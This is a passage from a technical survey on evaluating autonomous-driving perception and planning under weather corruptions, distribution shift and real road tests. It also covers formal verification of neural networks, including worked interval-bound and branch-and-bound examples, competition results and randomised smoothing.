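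DINOv3 differs from the original encoders in its architecture and training data, so the table can't show that freezing caused the improvement. In a second experiment, the researchers built LTF twice with the same smaller version of DINOv3 and let driving data change the encoder's weights in only one of them. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the restyled images, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned one 79.9. On the larger standard test set, the fine-tuned version scored 86.8 and the frozen one 86.4, so a developer who relied on ordinary tests would have chosen the planner that did worse on restyled images.

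Wang and colleagues call the geometric changes made by Flux negligible, but they report no measurement of them. However, planners with the frozen encoder lost at most 1% on the same images, so the images must still have contained most of what a planner needs for this score. Flux may still have altered details that rarely affect the score, such as a distant pedestrian. Although the styles were new to the planner's training on driving data, they were not necessarily new to the frozen encoder, which had learned from a very large collection of internet images that may well have included snow and old photographs.

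navdream is an open-loop test with cameras only. It can't show whether a planner that drifts slightly in one frame would recover in the next or drift further.

### Corrupted data and driving planners

nuScenes-C adds 27 types of corruption at five strengths to recorded drives from nuScenes. Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphWorld*, used its snow, rain and fog to compare their planner with three others. The table shows the percentage of planned paths that would have led to a collision, averaged over the first one, two and three seconds:

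| Planner | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On clean data, the planners are practically equal. In fog, SparseDrive's rate is 4.5 times as high as on clean data, while GraphWorld's about doubles. But the validation set has only about 6,000 labelled frames, so 0.08% is roughly five frames and 0.36% is about 22. The gap between SparseDrive and the others in fog is probably real, but the gap of 0.01 percentage points between GraphWorld and MomAD in snow is less than one frame.

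Liao and colleagues also corrupted nuScenes drives with darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, each at three strengths. The size of the effect depended on which output they measured. In fog, the UniAD planner's average path error rose 23%, from 0.66 to 0.81 metres, while its collision rate more than quadrupled, from 0.13% to 0.56%. Motion blur raised the collision rate to 1.18%, nine times the clean value.

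Relative losses can also make a poor planner look robust. OpenEMMA, which uses a vision-language model (a model that processes images and text together), had a collision rate of 0.58% on clean data and between 0.53% and 0.58% under every corruption. UniAD's rate was below 0.58% in darkness, brightness and fog despite its large relative losses, so a report should give both the absolute rate and the change.

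In the same study, Liao and colleagues also tested sensor fusion, using a planner they built that combines cameras, lidar and radar. Because lidar works in the dark, they darkened only the camera images. The planner's collision rate still rose from 0.14% to 0.25%, so having unaffected lidar data did not ensure that the planner relied on it.

### When accuracy holds but confidence does not

Mammen and colleagues tested five vision-language models in October 2026 by asking them questions about driving scenes under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. Two of the models were made for driving. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For the second, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than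 chance.

On 1,000 questions from French driving-theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence of robustness because the models answered only 44% to 56% of the questions correctly, and knowledge of traffic rules may be enough to answer some of them without examining the image closely. A tester can check this by repeating the questions with a blank image. If accuracy hardly falls, the test is a poor measure of perception.

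On a second dataset, with questions about the number, type and position of objects, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. DriveFusionQA, one of the driving models, was about as accurate under the same glare as before (36.4% compared with 35.3%), but its AUROC fell from 61.6% to 54.9%, which means its confidence had become less useful for recognising wrong answers. By contrast, when part of the lens was covered, the driving model Alpamayo became less accurate but its AUROC rose from 51.7% to 60.5%.

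When a test adds a distractor, the model's accuracy and confidence should stay the same. When a test degrades the sensor data, a drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, and confidence should fall with it so that the vehicle can respond. A tester who records only accuracy can't tell whether confidence falls too.

### Does the altered scene still mean the same thing?

Restyling images to look rainy may not hide any objects. navdream deliberately preserves the scene, so it tests whether a planner copes with the look of rain, but not with spray that covers a cyclist. Restyling doesn't make the road slippery either, and Baresi and colleagues state that they do not model changes in friction. The tester can add these effects one at a time, using a physical model for drops and spray and a closed-loop simulator for lower friction.

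Small objects are the hardest to preserve when a generator edits an image. Stable Diffusion, for example, works on a grid with one position for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 pixels tall has about the area of four blocks, so the generator can easily turn the person into a post. The filter used by Baresi and colleagues would miss this change because it compares only the road. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) describes a program that crops and enlarges each edited pedestrian, then uses a vision-language model to check whether the person looks realistic. For vehicles, it uses the model to check which way they face. A realistic person can still stand in the wrong place, so the tester also has to compare positions with the original labels. The safest option is to copy the original pixels of road users back into the new image, adjusted for brightness.

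Lane geometry needs its own measurement. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) compares the lanes that a network detects in generated video with the true lanes from the map. After a diffusion model made the video more realistic, the overlap fell from 52.1% to 51.0%. The small fall suggests that this step did little damage, but because the overlap was only 52% to begin with, the measurement is too coarse to confirm that a lane edge moved less than, say, 10 centimetres.

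Human review helps, although reviewers don't always agree. Participants in *AutoMT* (2025) rated 118 generated test cases, and 64.5% of the cases scored above neutral for consistency. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Reviewers should agree more on specific questions, such as "Is the pedestrian still at the kerb?", than on a general rating of realism.

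The tester should fix the rejection rule before running the model and report how many images the rule removed. The model under test must not serve as the filter, because it would reject the very images in which it no longer recognises the pedestrian. If reviewers check a random sample of 299 images that passed the filter and find none invalid, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the images that passed are invalid. Even 1% could outnumber the genuine failures of a good detector, so a person should look at every image on which the model failed.

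The generator may also leave traces in the image that affect the model. The tester can measure this effect by having the generator repaint a sunny scene as a sunny scene. Any drop in performance on these images comes from the repainting, not the weather.

### How well do synthetic corruptions predict real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two directly. They took models that assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, all trained on ordinary street images, and tested them on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Averaged over all corruptions, the correlation between a model's synthetic and real scores was 0.759. The results for single conditions varied widely:

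| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on synthetic snow predicted performance on real snow well, although the two look different to people. Synthetic fog accounted for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (0.349²), and a frost overlay predicted it better. The researchers' conclusion from the overall correlation, that developers need not photograph such conditions, is too strong for fog and night. A high correlation also shows only that models which do well on one set tend to do well on the other, not that their error rates are the same on both. It can therefore help developers choose between two encoders, but not estimate how often either will fail.

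The strength levels aren't tied to measured weather conditions, so "fog, level 3" doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres. Agnihotri and colleagues used level 3 of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for the models. To calibrate a level, the tester can photograph a target at known distances in real fog of measured density, then find the synthetic setting that reduces the target's contrast by the same amount. Where this isn't possible, testing at a series of increasing strengths is more useful than testing at one, because it shows where the model begins to fail. The human recognition thresholds described earlier can then help the tester decide whether the image still contained enough information at that strength.

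### Rare large errors and familiar corruptions

Suppose a shadow shifts one planner's path by 5 centimetres in 990 scenes and by 5 metres in ten. The average shift is about 10 centimetres, the same as for a planner whose path shifts by 10 centimetres in every scene, but only the first planner would leave its lane. The tester should therefore compare each altered scene with its own original, report the largest shifts as well as the average, and examine the worst scenes individually. Agnihotri and colleagues report each model's score on its worst corruption, but that score is still an average over many images. In navdream, DiffusionDrive with the frozen encoder lost only 0.7% of its overall score, but its collision measure fell from 98.3 to 97.7, widening its gap to 100 by about a third.

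A developer who finds a weakness will usually add similar images to the training data. After that, the same test mainly shows whether the model has learned those images. The planner of Liao and colleagues illustrates a less obvious form of this problem. One version adjusts its weights, without labels, on 32 samples from the test, and its collision rate in fog, rain and motion blur then equals its rate on clean data. The result is useful for a vehicle that has time to adapt, but it doesn't predict how the planner will perform in the first seconds of unfamiliar fog.

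Wang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping both the five test styles and the test scenes out of the additional training. But all ten styles came from the same generator, Flux, so the planners trained on five of them may have learned to cope with traces of Flux as well as with changes in appearance. A stricter test would hold out a whole family of changes, such as all lighting changes, and produce it with a different generator or a physical model. The developer should run this test rarely and not use its images to repair the model, because each such repair turns part of the test into training data.

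## Testing under real weather and on the vehicle

Recordings made in real rain include effects that repainted or corrupted images may leave out. But two real recordings rarely differ only in weather, because the traffic, the light and often the street also differ.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of sensor data changes, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. For example, a fleet that expands from Phoenix to Seattle drives on wet asphalt more often, but the correct label for a cyclist on wet asphalt is the same in both cities.

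Under label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the members of each class look the same. Suppose a detector examines regions of an image, recognises 95% of those that show a pedestrian, and mistakes 1% of the rest for pedestrians. In a city centre where one region in ten shows a pedestrian, 91% of its pedestrian reports are correct. On a motorway where one region in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, only 9% of those reports are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both places, but a confidence threshold that worked in the city produces mostly false alarms on the motorway.

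Under concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. On an empty street without lane markings, a planner should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. A change in labelling rules can have the same effect on a test. If a person on an electric scooter is labelled a pedestrian under the old rules and a cyclist under the new ones, the detector's score drops even though its output is the same.

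### Reweighting old test results

A developer who plans to enter a new city may want to predict performance there from existing tests. Under covariate shift, importance weighting can do this. Let p(x) be the frequency of an input in the old tests and q(x) its frequency in the new city. Each old test gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) describes this as a predominant approach with several well-known limitations. An illustrative example with 1,000 old tests shows how it works:

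| Weather | Old tests | Failures | Share of driving in the new city | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 950 | 19 (2%) | 60% | 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 |
| Rain | 50 | 5 (10%) | 40% | 0.40/0.05 = 8 |

The unweighted failure rate is 2.4% and the weighted rate is 5.2%. The weighted rate depends heavily on the 50 rainy tests. One more failure in rain would raise it by 0.8 percentage points, while one more in dry weather would raise it by 0.06 points.

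The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) recommends Kish's formula as an estimate that is easy to compute:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.63² + 50 × 8²) ≈ 279

The weighted estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 279 equally weighted tests. If the old data had contained only five rainy tests, each would have a weight of 80 and the effective sample size would be about 31. Large weights increase the variance of the estimate. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses limiting the weights, which reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift.

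The method doesn't work for conditions that are absent from the old data. If the old tests include no snow, p(x) is zero for snowy scenes and the weight is undefined. Suppose it snows during 3% of driving in the new city. The failure rate in snow could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate is uncertain by three percentage points, which is more than the unweighted rate of 2.4%.

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for individual camera images, so testers weight named categories such as "rain", as in the example. This weighting assumes that rain in the new city is as heavy as in the old one and falls on the same kinds of road.

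### When the rainy recordings come from elsewhere

Weather and place are often linked in driving data. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image collections, found snow tags on 10% of the New York City images in the BDD100K driving dataset but only 0.3% of those from Northern California. With equal numbers of images from both places, 97% of the snowy ones would show New York, so a model's low score on snowy images might reflect trouble with New York streets rather than with snow.

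Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded four routes in six weather and light conditions each, which makes it possible to see how large this effect can be. They scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes into a figure from 0 to 100. The detector YOLOv8 scored as follows:

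| Route | Direct sunlight | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34.9 | 19.5 |
| Campus | 29.7 | 38.8 |
| Rural | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| Residential | 27.0 | 44.8 |

The researchers also recorded on the campus in good light without glare, and YOLOv8 scored 41.7. In rain on the campus, it scored three points lower. If a developer instead compared the clear campus recording with a rainy one from another route, the rainy score would be 22 points lower with the highway recording and three points higher with the residential one.

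Comparing sun and rain on the same route removes the confounding, but the effect of rain still depends on the route. The detector scored 15 points lower in rain than in direct sunlight on the highway, but 18 points higher in the residential area. Averaged over the four routes, it did slightly better in rain (36.9 compared with 35.1), so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the loss on the highway. Each cell of the table is based on only 30 labelled images, which is too few to interpret differences of a few points.

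A benchmark can have the same problem by design. In the vehicle data of *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark for distribution shift, the training drives come from Moscow without rain or snow, and the shifted test drives differ in location, precipitation or both. This is a reasonable way to test how a model responds to unfamiliar data, but if the model does worse on drives that differ in both, the tester can't tell which change was responsible.

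### The same street in good and bad weather

*ACDC* (2021), by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, was an early large dataset for testing perception under real weather. It contains 4,006 images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, each with a matching image of the same scene in normal conditions. Annotators used the normal image to label objects that were hard to identify in the adverse one, and marked regions whose content was uncertain. Testers can therefore score a model separately on regions where the conditions only changed the appearance and on regions where they removed information.

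The pairs are imperfect because cars and pedestrians moved between the two drives, and the team mounted the camera differently for the normal recordings than for those in fog, rain and snow. But comparing them still isolates the effect of weather much better than comparing separate datasets. For example, DeepLabv2, a model that assigns a class to every pixel, scored 65.1 on Cityscapes, a dataset recorded in ordinary conditions, and 38.0 on ACDC. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. The 27-point gap combines the effects of weather, place and camera.

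Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a newer model, DeepLabv3+, on one condition at a time and tested it on the others. This makes it possible to distinguish a condition that is difficult from one that is merely unfamiliar:

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (normal) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
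| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Night is difficult even for the model trained on it, which scored 59.2, while the other specialists scored between 68.7 and 73.5 on their own conditions. Models not trained on night can do even worse, as the fog model scored 18.5 points less at night than the night model did. *ROAD* (2021) excluded all night videos from one training set and reported its lowest validation results on night videos, but without a night-trained model for comparison, it could not separate the difficulty of night from the lack of night training.

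The fog model scored 13.5 points higher in rain than the Cityscapes model, although it had never trained on rain. Training on fog may have helped it handle bad weather in general, or it may have benefited from training images taken with the same equipment and in similar places as the rain images. If the second explanation is right, some of the Cityscapes model's apparent weakness in rain comes from differences in equipment and location.

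Evaluations also need to report results by class. The fog and snow specialists had similar overall scores on their own conditions, 68.7 and 70.5, but the fog model scored 53.5 for people and the snow model 78.2. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog's effect on small, distant objects explains the gap. However, the fog and snow images show different scenes, so the people in the fog images may simply have been farther away.

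Later datasets add sensors and more varied routes. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues combined cameras with other sensors in MUSES, a set of 2,500 labelled images taken in diverse weather. For *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), Lisus, Papais and colleagues recorded 60 drives on nine routes, totalling 643 kilometres, with camera, radar and lidar. Many algorithms for estimating a vehicle's position did much worse on the more challenging roads, so results from repeating one easy route in every season would have been too favourable. For *FoMo* (2026), a robot covered six paths through a Canadian forest 12 times over a year, while a weather station took measurements every minute. The forest has little in common with a road, but similar measurements in a driving dataset would let a tester compare the recorded weather with the limits in the requirement.

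### Held-out cities and remembered streets

Testing a model on the same street in good and bad weather can give misleading results if the model was trained on that street. A planner that has memorized a bend can follow it even when fog hides it from the camera.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, showed that planners do remember places. In NAVSIM, the collection of real drives from which navdream takes its scenes, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers divided the data again by district, which reduced the overlap to 0.2% while keeping all four cities in both the training and test sets. They then trained planners on the original or the new division and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. The original versions might still have passed the same places on other drives. The table gives a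 composite driving score out of 100:

| Planner | Trained on the original division | Trained on separate districts |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Baseline without cameras or lidar | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The baseline receives only the vehicle's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly shows how much the different training sets matter alone. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at places that a training drive in the original split had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. The version trained on the original split also mapped road surface hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible road, which it could hardly have done without remembering the layout.

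Leaving a whole city out of training gave a similar result. DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes when they had not trained there, while the baseline lost 3.3. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no drop when they tested DrivoR the same way, but the benchmark they used includes computer-generated views away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues did not test whether memory helps in such views, so the disagreement is only partly resolved. The size of the loss also depends on the task. In *WILDS* (2020), a model trained on images from New York did only slightly worse on images from California, but the researchers concluded that harder tasks would make better tests.

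Gohari and colleagues got an encouraging result when they used a large image model, SAM3, to label their remaining recordings automatically and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. Its average mAP rose from 34.2 to 50.2, with a gain of 28.7 points in highway fog. A related problem is that the training images and the hand-labelled test images, though kept separate, came from the same drives, sampled twice a second. Some training images may therefore show the same cars on the same street half a second before or after a test image. The researchers would have to hold out entire routes to find out how much of the gain carries over to other streets.

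A test for weather robustness thus needs recordings of the same streets in good and bad weather, and the model must not have trained on any of those streets.

### Why small errors grow on the road

Even a well-designed set of recordings cannot show what happens after an error. Suppose a distorted image makes a car at 20 km/h point its front wheels five degrees in the wrong direction for half a second. With an ordinary wheelbase, this turns the car by about five degrees. If the model then steers straight ahead, the car drifts sideways by about half a metre every second. The wrong steering lasts for only 0.4% of a two-minute recording, so it barely changes the average error.

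Whether the drift becomes dangerous depends on how the model responds to it. Let eₖ be the car's sideways offset after k seconds, and suppose that a persistent distortion pushes it another 20 centimetres to the side each second:

eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + 0.2

The factor a describes how much of the existing offset remains each second after the model's corrections. If the model corrects half of it (a = 0.5), the offset settles at 40 centimetres. If it corrects nothing (a = 1), the car is two metres off after ten seconds. Driving off-centre also changes the camera's view, and a model trained on few images from that position may steer worse. If this raises a to 1.1, the offset reaches 3.2 metres after ten seconds. An open-loop test can measure the push of 20 centimetres but not a, because the recorded images follow the human driver's path whatever the model does. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous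 Driving* (2026) therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators and not as final evidence of driving quality.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ for other reasons too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop measures often penalise a safe path just because the human driver took a different one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same planners on recorded data and in a closed-loop simulator. Distance from the human's path had only a weak rank correlation with the simulator's driving score (−0.36 for seven planners, where −1 would be ideal). NAVSIM's score, which takes collisions and road departures into account, had a correlation of 0.90 for eight planners. But SafeDrive, a cautious planner, ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the simulator,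 which penalises slow driving. These correlations are rough because they cover so few planners, and the closed-loop tests did not use a real car.

### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran such a comparison on a public street. They collected 41 ways of altering camera images and 31 ways of altering lidar data, including rain, glare, blur, noise and missing regions, and applied them to two systems in a Volkswagen Passat. The first, a small end-to-end network, turns camera images into steering commands. The second, a modular lidar system, groups laser points into objects by geometric rules, so its results do not directly apply to learned encoders.

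The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. The researchers tested at three levels:

- **Recorded data:** They altered a 128-second recording at several strengths and compared the output with the output for the unaltered recording.
- **Vehicle hardware:** They replayed recordings on the car's computers to check that each alteration ran fast enough, within 33 milliseconds per camera image or 200 per lidar scan.
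- **Moving car:** They altered the live sensor data while the system drove at 20 km/h. They started with the strongest version and tried weaker ones after a failure, such as a collision, a departure from the road or violent steering at the start.

The hardware test determined what the team could try on the road. Five camera alterations were too slow, and the slowest physical model of snow took about 35 seconds per lidar scan. The researchers therefore wrote simpler versions that remove each laser point with a probability that rises with distance. These run fast enough but reproduce real snow less accurately.

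For the camera system, the rank correlation between offline steering error and failure rate on the road was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). None of the five combinations of alteration and strength that were worst offline was among the five worst on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61), and two of the five worst combinations offline were also among the five worst on the road.

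The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem. The paper lists one road run per alteration and strength, so a combination either failed or succeeded, and many tied for worst. Which five made the list may depend on how the researchers broke the ties. Individual cases show the mismatch more clearly. The camera errors in this table are mean squared differences in steering-wheel angle, in radians squared, averaged over all strengths:

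| Alteration | Offline result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: pixelation | Error of 0.10 | Oversteered at the highest strength after 72% of the route |
| Camera: high-pass filter | Error of 0.10 | Collided at the highest strength after 96% of the route |
| Camera: raindrops | Error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections remained | Failed at all three strengths |
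| Lidar: points removed at random | 74% of detections remained | Completed the route at the highest strength |

Brief errors explain part of this. A change in white balance, with a mean squared error of at most 0.03, once moved the steering command by 1.07 radians, about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. In the lidar runs, parked cars briefly disappeared from the object list and then returned. Lidar scans arrived five times a second, so a single missed scan left the planner without the obstacle for about 1.1 metres of driving. In the completed runs with reported detection rates, the system detected nearby vehicles at least 94% of the time, but that average does not show how long each gap lasted or where the car was at the time. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) likewise links inconsistency between successive planned paths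 to unstable control.

Camera failures also clustered by location, occurring at the start, around the middle of the route and beside parked cars near the end. The same steering error might have done no harm on a wide, straight road.

Offline tests are still useful for choosing what to try on the road, since a correlation of 0.56 is much better than guessing. But a developer who road-tested only the alterations that did the most harm offline would probably have skipped pixelation and the high-pass filter. Some road tests should therefore use a random sample of the alterations that looked harmless offline.

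### Retraining and real bad weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the camera network again with one altered copy of each original image, which doubled the training data. They compared the two versions on the full street in real conditions, alternating between them and driving each three times per condition:

| Condition | Completed runs, original network | Completed runs, retrained network |
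|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In adverse conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original network completed 1 of 12. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. All three of the original network's runs in sun glare ended in a collision, two of them after less than 15% of the route. In normal conditions, the retrained network also stayed slightly closer to the reference path, so the added robustness did not worsen ordinary driving.

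This is good evidence that simple synthetic alterations can help a network cope with real weather. But the researchers did not train a third version on twice as many unaltered images, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from the alterations rather than the additional training. Three runs per condition are also too few to estimate a failure rate, and even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of only 78%.

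The researchers trained and tested the network on the same street. They trained it in autumn and tested it in winter, and the parked cars changed from day to day, but the curves and buildings stayed the same. Poh and colleagues showed that a planner can use what it has memorized about a place, so this experiment can't show whether the network copes with glare or has memorized the street well enough to need less of the image.

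The study also used one vehicle at 20 km/h, on a route without junctions or pedestrian crossings. On a wet road, a car needs about four metres to brake from that speed, compared with 25 metres from 50 km/h. A heading error also moves the car sideways more slowly at the lower speed. None of the runs tested whether the car would detect a pedestrian stepping into the road in the rain.

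## What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input at a time, whether that input is an altered image or a real street in the rain. Formal verification aims to prove a property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The resulting certificate applies to one network with fixed weights, one set of inputs S and one property of the output. For a pedestrian detector, it might state that

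score(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S

where a positive score means "pedestrian" and S contains every version of one image in which no pixel value has changed by more than one grey level out of 255. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can finish with a proof, with a counterexample (an input in S that violates the property) or, if time runs out, with no answer.

### A certificate computed by hand

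Many perception networks use neurons that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, an operation called ReLU and written max(0, z). A toy detector with two such neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its input x is a change in brightness between −2 and 2, in arbitrary units:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds for each step from the bounds on its inputs. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The score therefore lies between 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and 3 − 0 + 0.2 = 3.2. The lower bound is negative, so the method can't prove that the detector always reports the pedestrian.

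It always does, because the true range is 0.2 to 2.2. Reaching −0.8 would require h₁ to be 0 and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, but h₁ is 0 only when x is −1 or less, and h₂ is 1 only when x is 2. The interval method does not account for both neurons depending on the same x. This loss of precision grows with depth. A neuron that sums 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1 turns 100 intervals of width 1 into one of width 10, and five such layers could widen the bounds by a factor of 100,000.

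Linear relaxation keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative value l and a positive value u, its output is at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For the toy detector, this gives h₁ ≥ α(x + 1) and h₂ ≤ (x + 2)/4, so

score ≥ α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/4 + 0.2

With α = 0 or α = 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.8, no better than before. With α = 0.25, x cancels out and the bound rises to −0.05. The choice of slope matters a great deal, but here even the best slope leaves the bound just below zero, so it doesn't prove the property.

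Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the neuron h₂ switches on. If x is at most 1, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.2. If x is above 1, both neurons are on and the score is exactly (x + 1) − (x − 1) + 0.2 = 2.2. The score is therefore positive in both cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. The verifier propagates linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, improves the slopes α by gradient ascent, and splits neurons when the bounds are still too loose. Additional parameters, β, bring the condition of each split, such as x ≤ 1, into the linear bounds. The verifier can also add constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values.

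### Why large networks are hard

Every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases a verifier must check. Twenty such neurons can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In the 2017 paper on their verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

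Verification is hard in the worst case because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and one rule of the puzzle is that at least one of a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 must hold. The neuron max(0, c − a − b) is 1 if the values violate this rule and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per rule, and a few more to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, finding an input that violates no rule means solving the puzzle. One set of problems in the 2026 competition consists of 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all of them, so not every network of this kind is hard to verify.

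### What verifiers handled in 2026

The 2026 competition compared 13 verifiers on 30 sets of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets a year earlier. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, but the rate varied widely between the image tasks:

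| Task | Network and images | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Reduced YOLOv2, 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classification with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classification with VGG16 | 138 million parameters, 224 × 224 pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters, cropped 64 × 64 images | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
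| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, 30 to 64 pixels wide | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, so most neurons stay on or stay off and the verifier has few cases to split. A vision transformer multiplies and normalises values that all depend on the input, and linear bounds on these operations are loose. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, used models with only two or three layers. These models classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most one grey level.

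The object-detection result is the closest to driving, but the property it proves is much weaker than the pedestrian requirement described earlier. The network proposes 845 boxes per image, and the property requires only that at least one of them still detect the object with enough confidence, so it doesn't rule out additional false boxes. The images are also only 52 pixels wide. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide in a full-HD frame would be about a quarter of a pixel wide at that size.

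The researchers who proposed each set of problems chose which ones to include, so these figures are not success rates for typical images. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a simple method could verify or for which an attack program had found a counterexample.

Verifiers can also be wrong. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but its proofs may still be wrong. On other problems, ACT received ten penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. The organisers therefore want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network uses rounded numbers. A developer who compresses the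 network for the vehicle's computer would need to verify the compressed version.

### Randomised smoothing

A different method works with networks of any size because it treats them as black boxes. Randomised smoothing, in the form developed by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, replaces a classifier with a vote. The program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy receives that answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the vote gives the same answer for every image within the distance

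R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula follows from the worst possible classifier. If the image moves by a distance D, the probability of the original answer can fall at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), which reaches one half when D equals R.

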